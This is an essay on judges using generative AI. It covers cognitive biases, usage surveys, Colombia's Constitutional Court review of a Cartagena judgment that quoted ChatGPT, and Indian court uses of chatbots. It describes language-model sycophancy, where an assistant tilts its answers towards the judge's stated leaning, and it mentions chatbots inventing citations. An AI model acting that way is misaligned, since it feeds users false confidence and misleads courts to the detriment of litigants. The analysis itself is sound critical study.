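# Judges Using Generative AI and the Risk of Confirming Tentative Rulings

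## Tentative rulings, chatbots and the ways a first view can harden

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images or sound in response to requests in ordinary language. Judges began to use it soon after chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, and some courts now have drafting assistants made for judges, which summarise the parties' filings, research the law or write draft rulings for a judge to edit. Most of the public argument has concerned fabricated citations, which refer to cases, quotations or statutes that do not exist. These errors are embarrassing, but anyone with access to a law library can catch them. A less discussed worry is how these tools affect the judge's own thinking. Judges usually have some view of a case before they hear argument, and the parties are entitled to a judge who can still change it. An assistant that will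 argue any position on request might help a judge test that first view, but it might also just supply more reasons for keeping it.

### From the papers to a decision

A contested question, such as a motion to exclude evidence, normally reaches a judge on paper. Suppose police in an American city stop a driver for a broken tail-light, hold him for 25 minutes until a dog arrives, and find pills in the car. The defence asks the court to exclude the pills because officers may not prolong a traffic stop without some new reason to suspect a crime. The prosecution answers that the driver's nervousness and changing story gave the officers one. Both sides attach exhibits, including a police report and the body-camera video.

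In courts that have the staff, a law clerk (in the United States, usually a recent law graduate) reads the filings first and writes the judge a memo on the facts and the law, often recommending a result. The judge reads the memo and some or all of the filings and forms a leaning, which is the result she favours at that moment, whether or not she has written it down. She may also make a tentative ruling, a provisional decision, usually written, that she reaches before argument and can still change. Some California courts publish their tentative rulings before the hearing so that the lawyers can respond to them. Elsewhere such drafts usually stay in chambers, the judge's private office. At the hearing, the lawyers argue and the judge asks questions. She then gives a decision with reasons, which is often an edited version of text she already had.

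The memo shapes this path well before any software does. A clerk chooses which facts come first and which precedents matter, and a judge who turns to the briefs afterwards reads them with a recommendation in mind. Clerks have also long worked in the opposite direction, writing the best available opinion for denial after the judge says "deny".

A clerk who has watched the video can tell the judge that the opinion "won't write", lawyers' phrase for a result that no honest reasoning can be found to support. A drafting assistant told to deny the motion will normally produce a denial in seconds. A slant in a product could also affect many judges, whereas a slant in a clerk's memos stays in one judge's chambers. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), a Washington Post report, notes that the start-up Learned Hand says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme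 Court use its tool.

A judge's private use of a chatbot also puts adversarial procedure at risk. Under that procedure, opposing parties present the facts and the law and may answer whatever could decide the case. The defence can challenge the dog handler's testimony because it hears it, but it can't challenge an unseen paragraph that a chatbot wrote in chambers about whether nervous drivers are usually hiding something. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on using language models to infer what the parties to a contract intended where the contract is silent, compares a judge's private query to an expert report that no party commissioned or can cross-examine.

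The comparison fits that use well because the model's answer adds something that was not in the record. It fits a chronology of the filings poorly. The parties never see the clerk's memo either, and few lawyers think they should, so the test is whether the output brings in facts or opinions from outside the record. A judge who uploads the filings and asks an open question may get a paragraph that mixes outside material with material from the record and doesn't distinguish them.

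### How a language model answers a question

Chatbots and drafting assistants both run on a large language model, a program that generates text. The program takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next, adds one of the likelier candidates and repeats. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, followed by training in which developers reward the answers that raters prefer. The user's question is part of the text so far, so its wording affects the answer. Given the same record, "Why was this stop lawful?" makes reasons for lawfulness likely to follow, and "Why was this stop unlawful?" makes reasons against it likely. "Was this stop lawful?" leaves more room for either answer. Many current systems search a legal database or write out long working before they answer, which helps with accuracy, but the question's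 wording also affects the search and the working. The same process produces fabricated citations, because a plausible case name followed by a plausible volume number is a likely string of text whether or not the case exists.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, told Wu how he would use an AI tool on a motion to decide a hypothetical age-discrimination case without a trial. He would upload everything and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. This is a sensible way to start on volumes of deposition transcripts, but it looks only for one side's evidence. He would need a second query to find passages suggesting that the employer dismissed the worker for poor performance. Before a hearing, Rodriguez might also ask for the weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, and he would get a fair picture only if he asked the same about the defendant's.

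### Four biases and one motion

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, answer or draft on later judgment. Suppose the judge in the traffic-stop case reads a draft denying the motion before anything else. She then reads all the briefs carefully and watches the video, but still ends up closer to denying the motion than if she had started without a draft. A clerk's draft could have the same effect.

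Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. The draft includes a statement that the driver agreed to wait for the dog. The video shows no such agreement, but the judge never plays it because the summary looks complete and links to the exhibit. Unlike anchoring, which can affect a judge who checks everything, automation bias is a failure to check. It can occur at any stage, including the last, when software proofreads a finished ruling and reports no errors.

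Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing information in a way that supports a view already held. Suppose a judge has read the papers on a motion without using an AI assistant and leans towards denying it. She then asks the assistant for decisions that upheld stops of about half an hour, receives six genuine ones, and never asks for decisions that went the other way. Or she asks for both, but reads the contrary decisions looking for ways to distinguish them. In both cases, the assistant's citations are accurate and the bias comes from the judge.

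Sycophancy, by contrast, is a fault in the software. It is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view its user has expressed. If a judge types that she is inclined to deny the motion and asks whether that is right, she gets a qualified yes, and she would have got the same reply if she had said she was inclined to grant it. A simple test is to submit the request twice, changing only the stated leaning, and compare the answers.

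Sycophancy and confirmation bias reinforce each other, and together they can make a judge much too confident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge is 60% confident that denial is correct, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She consults an assistant without revealing her leaning. It reaches the right result 80% of the time, whichever result that is, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If it also favors denial, she should multiply her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises her confidence to 86%. Now suppose she states her leaning first, and the assistant agrees 90% of the time when the leaning is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement should now multiply her odds by only 0.9/0.8, which raises her confidence to about 63%. Whatever the numbers, agreement is weak evidence when the assistant would have agreed almost as often if she were wrong. The two answers look identical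 on the screen, and a judge who treats the second as if it were the first gains 23 points of unwarranted confidence.

### The order of consultation

Which of these errors deserves most worry depends largely on whether the judge forms a view before or after seeing what the AI system says. If she sees a draft first, she has little of her own to confirm, so anchoring and automation bias are the main dangers. If she has already made up her mind, she is harder to anchor because she is anchored to her own view. But she may reveal her leaning in the request and get back a fluent, well-cited opinion in her favour that feels like corroboration.

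American judges who adopted generative AI early tend to recommend deciding a case before consulting it. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises 13 one-hour interviews with these judges, held across ten states in October and November 2025. All of them insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, which covered the same interviews, those who had tried drafting opinions with AI did so only after deciding the case independently. Several compared the software to a judicial intern and said they gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

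That habit is a good guard against fabricated citations, since someone who knows the field will notice an unfamiliar case. But it also means the judge uses the software only on questions where she already has a view. She will readily accept an answer that matches her view and suspect a machine error when one doesn't. Because those suspicions are often correct, she will find it hard to see a problem with the habit.

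A judge may use AI both before and after forming a view in the same case. Rodriguez told Wu that he usually begins preparing for a hearing with an AI-made timeline of the case and the parties' claims, so software has selected the salient events before he has a leaning. In areas of law he knows especially well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, described starting from a draft and then adding facts, case law and findings, which he said always saves time over starting from scratch. He also said that he does not rely on AI to decide how to rule. But a draft ruling generally includes a result, and his description does not make clear whether the judge has chosen that result before the draft appears.

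Some requests a judge makes to a chatbot after deciding a case carry less risk because they are narrower. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* describes how Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, uploads a judgment once he has finished writing it and has the judiciary's secure chatbot look for inconsistencies. This check can improve the text, but it does not reconsider the losing side's case, and he does not suggest that it should.

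Other judges use the output in ways that let the parties respond. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that in technical cases she asks the software what questions a judge should ask the litigants, based on their briefs. "Some of it is junk, right?" she said. But a poor question takes only a minute of the hearing, and a lawyer's answer to a good one may change her mind.

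In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores, the statistical predictions that some criminal courts consult when they set bail or pass sentence. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions so far, and that judges often override them. They also distinguished three questions that people tend to confuse: how accurate a tool is, whether it predicts better than a judge does, and how it affects the judge's decisions. A good answer to one does not settle the others. Judges may not resist draft rulings in the same way, because a draft ruling is a complete decision with reasons, while a risk score is one number considered alongside the file.

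### How many judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in their study population, with bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges represented in proportion to their numbers. The survey went out in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded. Just over 60% of them had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Rodriguez is a co-author but saw only aggregated or de-identified answers.

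LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives the margin of error as about nine percentage points either way. That margin accounts for random sampling error but not for the 390 judges who did not reply. The share of users in the full sample could range from about 14%, if none of those judges had ever used AI, to about 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who were especially interested in the subject, or uneasy about it, may well have responded at different rates from the rest. Only six appeals judges responded.

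The judges' answers also varied with the question. When Jaitley and colleagues asked what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work at all, including fifteen who had just reported using a listed tool. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Very few reported uses closer to the decision: 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% (two of the 110 judges) to "make decisions".

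Those low figures are somewhat reassuring about drafting but less so about judges' leanings, because first views come from early research. One respondent described using AI "as a tool, like a treatise, before beginning legal research". The list of uses covered tasks but not timing, so it cannot show how many judges consult AI before they have a view and how many after. About 40% of judges said that their staff used AI for legal research, several did not know whether their staff used it at all, and 24% had no official policy. One judge told of a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question, in which ten of the eleven cases were fake.

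State courts seemed slower to adopt AI. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reported on a spring 2025 survey of 443 judges and court professionals, only 17% of whom said that their court used generative AI. The question was about the court, so a judge with a private ChatGPT account could truthfully have answered no. The survey came from the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools to courts.

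Figures from other countries are older or less specific. UNESCO (2024) reports that in its 2023 survey, 44% of "judicial operators", a group wider than judges, had used tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), judges across the courts and tribunals service in England and Wales now have Microsoft's Copilot assistant on their official platform, but this access is little evidence of how much they use it.

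Brazil's National Council of Justice surveyed judges and court staff about generative AI. Its report on the results, *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024), found that about half had tried generative AI, though not always for court work, and that most used it rarely or occasionally. Most relied on open tools from the internet, and few had one from their court. Most did not tell colleagues or superiors when they used it. Maranhão links this partly to doubts about whether the use was lawful, and warns that it makes internal review harder. A colleague who does not know that software wrote a passage has no particular reason to check it.

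## Colombia: the Cartagena health-fee ruling and the Constitutional Court's review

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, included his questions to the chatbot and its answers in a judgment, unlike the Brazilian judges who did not disclose their use of AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) later reviewed the case and found the judgment valid, mainly because he had consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision. Because the questions and answers are public, anyone can see how the consultation could and could not have affected his view.

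### A child's claim and two rulings

Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323/24* (2024), the review ruling, uses the invented names Blanca and Emilio for the mother and her son. Emilio has autism and attends psychological, occupational and speech therapy. His health insurer charged co-payments and "moderating fees", which are meant to discourage needless use of services. In August 2022 Blanca, a single mother without steady work, asked the insurer to waive the charges and pay for transport to the therapy sessions. When that failed, she filed a tutela, a fast court action that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right.

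The insurer answered that autism is not, strictly speaking, a mental disability. It argued that the exemption for people with mental disabilities covered Emilio only if a team of specialists certified that he had one. It added that no doctor had ordered the transport.

On 7 December 2022 a municipal court ruled for Blanca, ordering the insurer to cover transport to therapy and to stop charging for Emilio's care for as long as his parents could not afford it. The court refused her request for a general order of "comprehensive treatment" because it found no proof that a doctor had prescribed any. The insurer appealed and repeated its arguments.

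Judge Juan Manuel Padilla García of the First Labour Court of Cartagena heard the appeal and upheld the ruling in full on 30 January 2023. He stated the position he would take, listed the constitutional provisions that applied, and described a 2016 Constitutional Court decision, T-674, with very similar facts. He then found that the insurer had not rebutted Blanca's statement that she could not pay, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to Emilio's care. He could have ended the ruling there, but he announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", citing a 2022 statute on information technology in court proceedings as his authority. He used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5.

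### Four questions and what they invited

The Cartagena judge asked ChatGPT four questions. During the Constitutional Court's review, three officials from the office of the judge in charge of the case put the questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again, using separate accounts and devices. One typed the same words, another first claimed to be a Colombian labour judge, and the third claimed to be a law student. The table compares the answers in the judgment with those received by the official who claimed to be a labour judge.

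| Question, in translation | Answer in the 2023 judgment | Answer to the supposed labour judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic minor exempt from paying moderating fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It may depend on the type of disability and the family's finances |
| Should judges grant tutelas in these cases? | Probably, if the fee harms the child's right to health, but each case is unique | A tutela may be proper if the fee obstructs therapy, but the judge must weigh the facts |
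| Is charging the fee in these cases a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases, especially for poor families | In principle it should not be, but it can be if the burden is excessive |
| Has the Constitutional Court decided similar cases favourably? | Yes (it named no decision) | Yes (it named no decision) |

Padilla García's wording favoured Blanca throughout. In Spanish, his first question is a statement between question marks, roughly "autistic minor is exempt from paying?", and ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes, that is correct". He asked whether such fees are a barrier to care just after writing that they were. In his last question, he asked only about favourable decisions. None of his prompts mentioned the insurer's argument that an autism diagnosis does not by itself amount to a mental disability, which was the main legal point in dispute. He could have addressed it directly by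 asking, "When may an insurer charge this fee to a child with autism?"

The questions could have been more leading, though. The judge did not tell ChatGPT what he had decided or ask it to defend the result, and a yes-or-no question at least allows a negative answer.

The officials' exercise also suggests that the wording of the questions only partly explains the answers the judge received. A little over a year after the judge used ChatGPT, one official typed the judge's first question word for word, and ChatGPT replied that such exemptions vary by country. To the last question, it replied that it had no access to case-law databases and that favourable decisions were possible. The Corte Constitucional concluded that the answers change over time and with the context a user supplies.

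That conclusion is fair, but the test was small. For each question, the ruling reproduces at most one answer to the judge's exact wording and one to a user posing as a labour judge. It omits the answers given to a user posing as a law student. The software behind the name "ChatGPT 3.5" may have changed in the meantime. Nobody asked the opposite question or stated a leaning, so the test can't measure sycophancy. It does show that the original "yes" was poor evidence about Colombian law, since the same question later produced no such answer.

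The officials also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. The answer was no, and the Court took this as a sign that the tool knows its own limitations. This inference is strange in a ruling that warns judges against trusting the chatbot's statements. ChatGPT produced its description of itself by the same process as its description of the health-fee rules, so it might be just as wrong.

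### The Court's reasoning

The Constitutional Court chooses which tutela rulings to review, and in April 2023 a selection panel did not select this one. Two of the Court's judges and the national ombudsman urged the Court to review it, and a later panel selected it. A three-judge chamber decided the case on 2 August 2024, and Juan Carlos Cortés González wrote the ruling. The chamber decided on its own initiative to examine the use of ChatGPT.

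The Corte Constitucional started from the constitutional right to due process. This includes the right to what Colombian lawyers call the "natural judge", a competent, independent and impartial judge whom the law has designated in advance. The court then reasoned that this judge has to be human. The Constitution and the statute on the judiciary require judges to be citizens with law degrees, and neither provides for a machine.

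Under the Constitutional Court's reasoning, a judge breaches due process by letting AI replace his own reasoning when he interprets the facts, weighs the evidence, gives reasons or reaches the decision. The Court accepted that judges may use AI to manage files, find case law, and correct or summarise text, provided that someone checks the work. It added false reasons as a separate ground of invalidity, so a decision may be invalid solely because the judge unknowingly based it on something a chatbot invented.

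The outcome then depended on whether ChatGPT had replaced Padilla García's reasoning. The Court found that it had not, because he had reasoned through the case and decided it before he consulted the chatbot. The Court relied on the order of the judgment, in which the ChatGPT passage comes after the analysis of the case, and on the judge's testimony under oath that the decision was his and that he had used the chatbot as one more working tool. It therefore found no breach of due process and held that the judgment was fully valid.

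The Court still called the judge's use of ChatGPT improper. He had respected privacy, since he typed nothing about Emilio or the parties. But he had not fully met the duty of transparency, even though he had disclosed the use and copied out every question and answer. ChatGPT's answers depend on context and instructions, and the Court considered his account of how he had used it "only partial".

The judge also fell short on responsibility, which includes checking the tool's answers. His judgment stated that he had verified the information, yet the first answer named the wrong law. The Court traced the fee rules to other instruments. (Colombia's statute on the right to health is Law 1751 of 2015, whose number differs by two from the one ChatGPT gave.) The Court also objected to his questions because they were aimed at resolving the case and were put to a tool with no special training in Colombian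 law. In its view, a judge may ask such a tool what autism is or where to look for case law on autistic children's right to health, but not how to decide the case, and must treat the answers as risky.

### Is it safer to consult AI after deciding?

The Court was more confident than the evidence justifies that Padilla García reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. Judges don't always write a judgment in the order they thought it through, so one who asked ChatGPT first could still put its answers at the end. His testimony deserves some credit, since there would probably have been no review if he hadn't disclosed using ChatGPT, but he was defending his conduct by the time he testified.

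When the judge consulted ChatGPT matters little in this case, because the judgment would stand without the ChatGPT passage. The 2016 precedent and the insurer's failure to rebut Blanca's claim of poverty are enough to support the result. Whether a judgment stands without the AI passage is arguably a better test than when the judge consulted the AI. This test also deals with an awkward point in the Constitutional Court's ruling, which forbids judges to use AI to give reasons but upholds a judgment that adopted ChatGPT's answers as part of its reasons.

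If Padilla García decided the case before consulting the chatbot, he didn't hand the decision over to it, which is all the Constitutional Court needed to find the judgment valid. But the chatbot was then unlikely to change his mind, because a judge who has already decided readily accepts an answer that matches his view and distrusts any other. His explanation to the Court comes close to describing this. He said he had used the generated text because it fitted what he "intuitively" recognised as the direction of the Court's own case law. He offered this as a reason for trusting the text, but if a judge accepts an answer because it matches his view, the match can't also support that view.

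The judge may have overlooked the wrong statute because it supported the ruling he already favored. If he had read that Law 1753 obliged him to rule for the insurer, he would presumably have looked it up. But this is only one error in one judgment, and haste explains it equally well.

A good reply to this criticism is that a check that could not change the result also did no harm. The insurer lost for reasons that did not depend on ChatGPT. The municipal court had reached the right result before ChatGPT came into the case, and the Constitutional Court confirmed that Emilio was exempt on the basis of legislation that ChatGPT had not mentioned. A consultation that could overturn a judge's reasoned decision would be much more alarming, because a machine's answer might then settle the case. On this view, an AI system is safest when it is consulted last and changes nothing.

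This seems correct as a defence of the judgment's validity, but it is weaker as a defence of the practice because it assumes that nobody gave the answers any weight. Four answers that agree with a judge's tentative view might lead him to stop looking sooner. They might also lead readers of the judgment, including the losing party's lawyer, to think that the result had independent support. If the answers carried no weight, there was no reason to print them. Padilla García said he wanted to save drafting time, but adding text to a finished argument and verifying it both take time. The Court itself complained of unnecessary and superfluous argument.

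The reply also leaves out a gap in the order that a real check might have found. The order that Padilla García upheld covered transport to the therapy sessions prescribed in July 2022, but not to specialists or diagnostic tests. The Constitutional Court changed the outcome in Blanca's favour by extending the order to all the care that Emilio needs for his autism. The gap was not obvious, because Blanca had asked only for transport to therapy, but a tutela judge may grant more than the claimant requests. Padilla García might have found it by asking what the order failed to cover, but all four of his questions dealt with the fees, on which he had already made up his mind.

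Protecting privacy made it harder for the judge to use the chatbot to check his ruling. The Court praised him for entering nothing about the case, which was clearly the right choice with a free public chatbot. But without details of the insurer's defence or the mother's income, he couldn't use it to check whether he had dealt with them properly. A secure tool inside the court system would ease that conflict, and the Court encouraged the judiciary to build one.

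The Court treated consulting AI after the decision as decisive for a judgment's validity. As a result, a judge who asks an open question early, learns of an argument he had missed and changes his mind now runs more legal risk than one who decides alone and then asks for agreement. The Court did not intend to encourage the second practice, but judges who draft with review in mind will notice that it is safer.

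### The twelve principles

The Court gave this part of its ruling effect beyond the parties, and in paragraph 423 it listed twelve principles for the use of tools such as ChatGPT in Colombian courts.

Several of the Court's principles restate the tests it had just applied. *Responsibility* means that users are trained, can explain where the output came from and why they needed it, and verify it. *Privacy* protects personal and sensitive data. *Non-substitution of human rationality* means that people make the decisions and are accountable for them. *Seriousness and verification* requires strict scrutiny of the tool's sources and limits, while *risk prevention* requires controls against invented, outdated, inconsistent or biased output. *Equality and fairness* means removing discrimination caused by biased tools. *Human control* lets people have AI-assisted decisions examined, through access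 to information and appeals that human authorities resolve.

The others are broader. Judges and staff should develop personal standards of conduct (*ethical regulation*) and follow the judiciary's shared standards (*good practices and collective standards*). Their use of AI should keep pace with legal, social and technical change (*continuous monitoring and adaptation*), and it should make justice easier or quicker to obtain (*suitability*).

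*Transparency* comes first in the list and matters most for the parties. The Constitutional Court defined it as showing clearly and precisely how and to what extent a court used the tool, and where the results appear in the proceedings or decision, so that those affected know about the output and have an "effective possibility" of contesting it. A footnote saying only "the court used AI" would not meet this definition, because it gives the parties nothing specific to contest.

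By that standard, the main problem in Cartagena was timing, which the Court did not mention. The insurer learned of ChatGPT's answers from the judgment that disposed of its appeal. Its only remaining recourse was discretionary review by the Constitutional Court, which at first declined to take the case. If judges can safely use AI only after deciding, the parties will normally first see its output in the decision, and they can contest it only where a further remedy exists. The Court named a few such remedies, including an ordinary appeal, a motion to annul the proceedings, and a new tutela against the judgment. But a party who can only appeal has to persuade a different judge, and the judge who consulted the chatbot never hears the party's response.

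The principles also address faults in the tool much more than faults in the question. A judge could check every citation, protect all the data and disclose everything, and still ask only for reasons to keep his view. The Court came closest to addressing this problem when it criticised Padilla García's questions, but it objected that they asked how to resolve the case and did not mention that they were one-sided.

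### The Judicial Council's guidelines and later cases

The Court gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers the judiciary, four months to publish guidance. The Council issued *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* on 16 December 2024, and it applies to judges and staff in all of Colombia's courts. In the Council's July 2024 survey, about 30% of the judicial employees who responded had used AI at work, mostly free or commercial generative tools, and almost 92% wanted guidelines.

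The agreement sorts permitted uses by risk. Routine tasks such as translation and scheduling carry the fewest conditions. Searching for case law, summarising judgments and generating ideas or arguments require a detailed review of the output. The most sensitive uses require special care over transparency, accountability and privacy. They include summarising facts and testimony, helping with work that affects a judgment's reasons, and simulating how a particular case might be decided.

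Under Article 8, judges should avoid the free versions of general chatbots, a rule that would have excluded Padilla García's choice. They must not use AI to assess evidence, make value judgments or solve legal problems, and they may not give reasons or adopt decisions "based exclusively" on a tool's answers. It is hard to see how a judge could simulate the decision of a case without asking the tool to solve a legal problem. The most likely reading is that AI may assist with these tasks as long as the judge does them too, but the text could be clearer. For the two riskier groups, judges also must not use tools whose training data, processing or functioning they cannot find out about, which, read literally, excludes most commercial chatbots.

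The Higher Council of the Judiciary seems to allow judges more than the Court did. The Court barred judges from asking a non-specialised tool how to resolve a case, whereas the Council's agreement lets them simulate decisions, with safeguards. It has no rule on whether the judge must form a view first. A Colombian judge with a leaning may therefore have a suitable tool write the opposite ruling and check how sound it is, which is a much harder test than anything Padilla García tried. But the agreement also allows her to simulate only the ruling she prefers.

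Article 10 specifies what transparency requires when AI affects a substantive decision. The judge must record the tool, the model, the provider, the date, the purpose and the prompts, and must mark any text that the tool produced. The prompts are the most valuable part of this record because a losing party can use them to show that every question leaned one way. The date may help show whether the judge consulted the tool before or after deciding. But the duty to mark text covers only output that the judge reproduces or incorporates. If she asks for the best argument against her view, gets a strong one and leaves it out, the parties will see her prompt but not the answer. They could run the prompt again but might get a quite different answer, as the Constitutional Court's officials found.

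The judiciary's training school, Escuela Judicial, has since built an AI course around the Court's ruling and the agreement. Enforcement is easiest when compliance can be checked against records. In the case that led to Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026), which concerned a lawyer's suspect citations, the Supreme Court asked its own case-law office whether the cited rulings existed. No office could confirm in the same way that a judge had asked a chatbot a fair question.

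A criminal case involving a judge's own draft is closer to the Cartagena problem. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, a trial court uploaded a signed draft judgment that transcribed testimony and stated conclusions about the defendant's guilt. The defence asked for the judge's removal, arguing that the judge had prejudged the case. The trial court replied that it had uploaded the file by mistake and that the draft was not final. The Supreme Court held that the draft's existence was enough to raise reasonable doubts about neutrality, and it sent the case to another judge but let the steps already taken in the trial stand. It also found passages showing that someone had used generative AI to structure the analysis of the evidence, and warned that such tools cannot replace a judge in performing judicial functions.

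The objection of prejudgment would have been just as strong if a clerk had typed every word, but the software makes it easier for a court to have a complete, reasoned conviction on file long before it needs one. The criminal case also puts a limit on the Constitutional Court's approval of deciding first. Padilla García decided after the insurer had filed its appeal and presented its arguments, whereas the defence in the criminal case complained that the decision was ready early.

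## India: a bail order, a service dispute and invented precedents

Two months after the Cartagena ruling, an Indian judge printed an exchange with ChatGPT in an order refusing bail, under the heading "Post-reasoning". Judges elsewhere in India have since used chatbots with more at stake. One in Manipur looked up information the government had failed to give him. A trial judge and a tribunal supported their decisions with precedents that do not exist.

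### The bail order

Police accused Jaswinder Singh of joining an armed attack on two unarmed men in Ludhiana, Punjab. One man lost a finger and the other died. The Punjab and Haryana High Court decided Singh's request for bail in *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another* (2023). Singh argued that detention before trial would irreversibly harm him and his family. He also claimed parity, which in Indian bail law means equal treatment with co-accused who have been released. The State answered that a man with his record was likely to offend again.

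Justice Anoop Chitkara reserved his decision on 21 February 2023 and gave it on 27 March. Under the heading "Reasoning", he went through the injuries, the complainant's account, the blade that police had recovered and Singh's two earlier attempted-murder cases. He then took a definition of cruelty from an 1890 American case on the electric chair. He wrote that a court should ordinarily refuse bail once it forms a provisional view that the accused acted cruelly, and must give reasons if it grants bail. He rejected the parity argument and found no case for release.

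He turned to the chatbot only after that, to assess what he called the "worldwide view". He asked ChatGPT, "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?" In the first half of its answer, ChatGPT wrote that this depends on the jurisdiction, but that judges may see such defendants as dangerous or likely to flee, and may refuse bail or set it very high. The second half was about the presumption of innocence. ChatGPT wrote that all defendants are entitled to bail unless there are compelling reasons to deny it, and that even someone accused of a cruel assault may get it if the judge finds no danger or flight risk.

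ChatGPT's answer is nearly worthless as a survey of world law because it names no country, statute or case. The second half is more interesting because it contradicts Chitkara's rule. He had written that cruelty ordinarily rules out bail and that a judge who grants it must explain why, whereas ChatGPT put the burden on the other side. A judge who was testing his own view would have stopped to consider the conflict, and Chitkara had good replies. Indian law leaves bail on a murder charge to the court's discretion, so "entitled" was wrong, and Singh's record made him a poor candidate for an exception that depends on posing no danger. But Chitkara gave neither reply, and after copying out the objection he went straight on to a disclaimer.

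In the Cartagena ruling, slanted questions drew agreeable answers. Chitkara's question was slanted too, since it called the accused men "assailants" and assumed the cruelty, but the answer was fairly balanced. It did no more good than an agreeable one would have. SCC Online, an Indian legal publisher, credited him with disclosing his use of ChatGPT and said he had used it "only to discard it". That description is too generous, because a judge who discards an argument normally explains what is wrong with it.

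Chitkara's disclaimer does not establish that ChatGPT's answer had no effect on bail. He wrote that neither the reference to ChatGPT nor "any observation made hereinabove" expressed an opinion on the merits, and he told the trial court to disregard these comments. Indian judges routinely add a sentence like this to bail orders so that the trial judge does not treat their comments as findings of guilt. It covers Chitkara's own reasons as well as the chatbot's answer, and his own reasons did affect the bail decision. He comes closer to ruling out an effect in the next sentence, where he explains that he meant only to give a broader picture of bail law when cruelty is a factor.

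The heading "Post-reasoning" doesn't settle the matter either because, as in Cartagena, the judge may not have written in the order in which he worked. He gave no date for the consultation, and he had five weeks between reserving the decision and announcing it. Malik, who reported the order for *The Tribune* on the day it came out, accepted the heading and wrote that the judge had asked his question "post-reasoning". The judge probably did ask it then, since his reasons are complete without the answer, which partly disagrees with them.

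Nothing in the order suggests that Chitkara showed the exchange to the lawyers before he ruled. Like the insurer in Cartagena, Singh apparently first saw the chatbot's answer in the ruling, when he could respond only by going to the Supreme Court or applying for bail again later. He lost little in this case, because the answer helped him more than it hurt him and the result rested on the evidence and his record.

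Chitkara may have been more unfair to Singh by relying on cruelty without hearing argument on it than by using ChatGPT. In the order's short summary of the arguments, the State opposed bail only because of Singh's criminal past, and cruelty first appears in the judge's own reasoning. If the State never raised it, Singh's lawyer had no reason to address the rule that counted most heavily against his client. If Chitkara had asked the two lawyers his question about cruelty at the hearing, he would have heard an argument about Indian law from people who knew the file.

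### Filling a gap in the government's case

In a case at the High Court of Manipur, the judge did put his question to the lawyers first. Md Zakir Hussain belonged to a village defence force, whose members help the local police. An accused man escaped from custody while Hussain was on duty, and in January 2021 the police removed Hussain for alleged dereliction of duty. He asked the court to reinstate him.

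The court directed the State's lawyer to explain the procedure for removing members of the force. *Manipur HC Relies on ChatGPT Research to Reinstate Dismissed VDF Personnel* (Sourav, 2024) reports that the police superintendent's affidavit left out the procedure. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, quotes Justice A. Guneshwar Sharma as writing that he was then "compelled to do extra research through Google and ChatGPT 3.5". The Sangai Express' *With help of AI, HC reinstates dismissed VDF man* (2024) says he wanted information on how the force was set up and its conditions of service. The Hindu reports that on 8 May 2024 he found that the police had removed Hussain without an enquiry or a chance to be heard, and the court reinstated Hussain.

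Sharma was looking for a fact he did not have, so confirmation bias was less of a danger than it is for a judge who wants support for a finished ruling. The answer might also have changed the result, because the State would have had a defence if the service rules had allowed the police to remove a member without an enquiry.

The same facts make Sharma's use riskier than Chitkara's. Chitkara could have deleted ChatGPT's answer without changing his reasons, whereas Sharma was bringing information into the case from outside the record. A general chatbot is also likely to make things up about a subject like a village defence force in Manipur, because it was trained on little text about it. Sharma also searched Google, which was a sensible precaution if it led him to an official document that he could rely on instead.

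The State deserves little sympathy, since it had been asked directly and had not answered. Hussain would arguably have won anyway, because Indian courts generally expect officials to hear a person before dismissing him, whatever the service rules provide. Still, the judge reinstated Hussain because nobody had heard him, and by the same principle should have let the State respond to the chatbot's output. The court could easily have sent the search results to both lawyers and given them a week to correct any mistakes.

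### Invented precedents in Vijayawada and Mumbai

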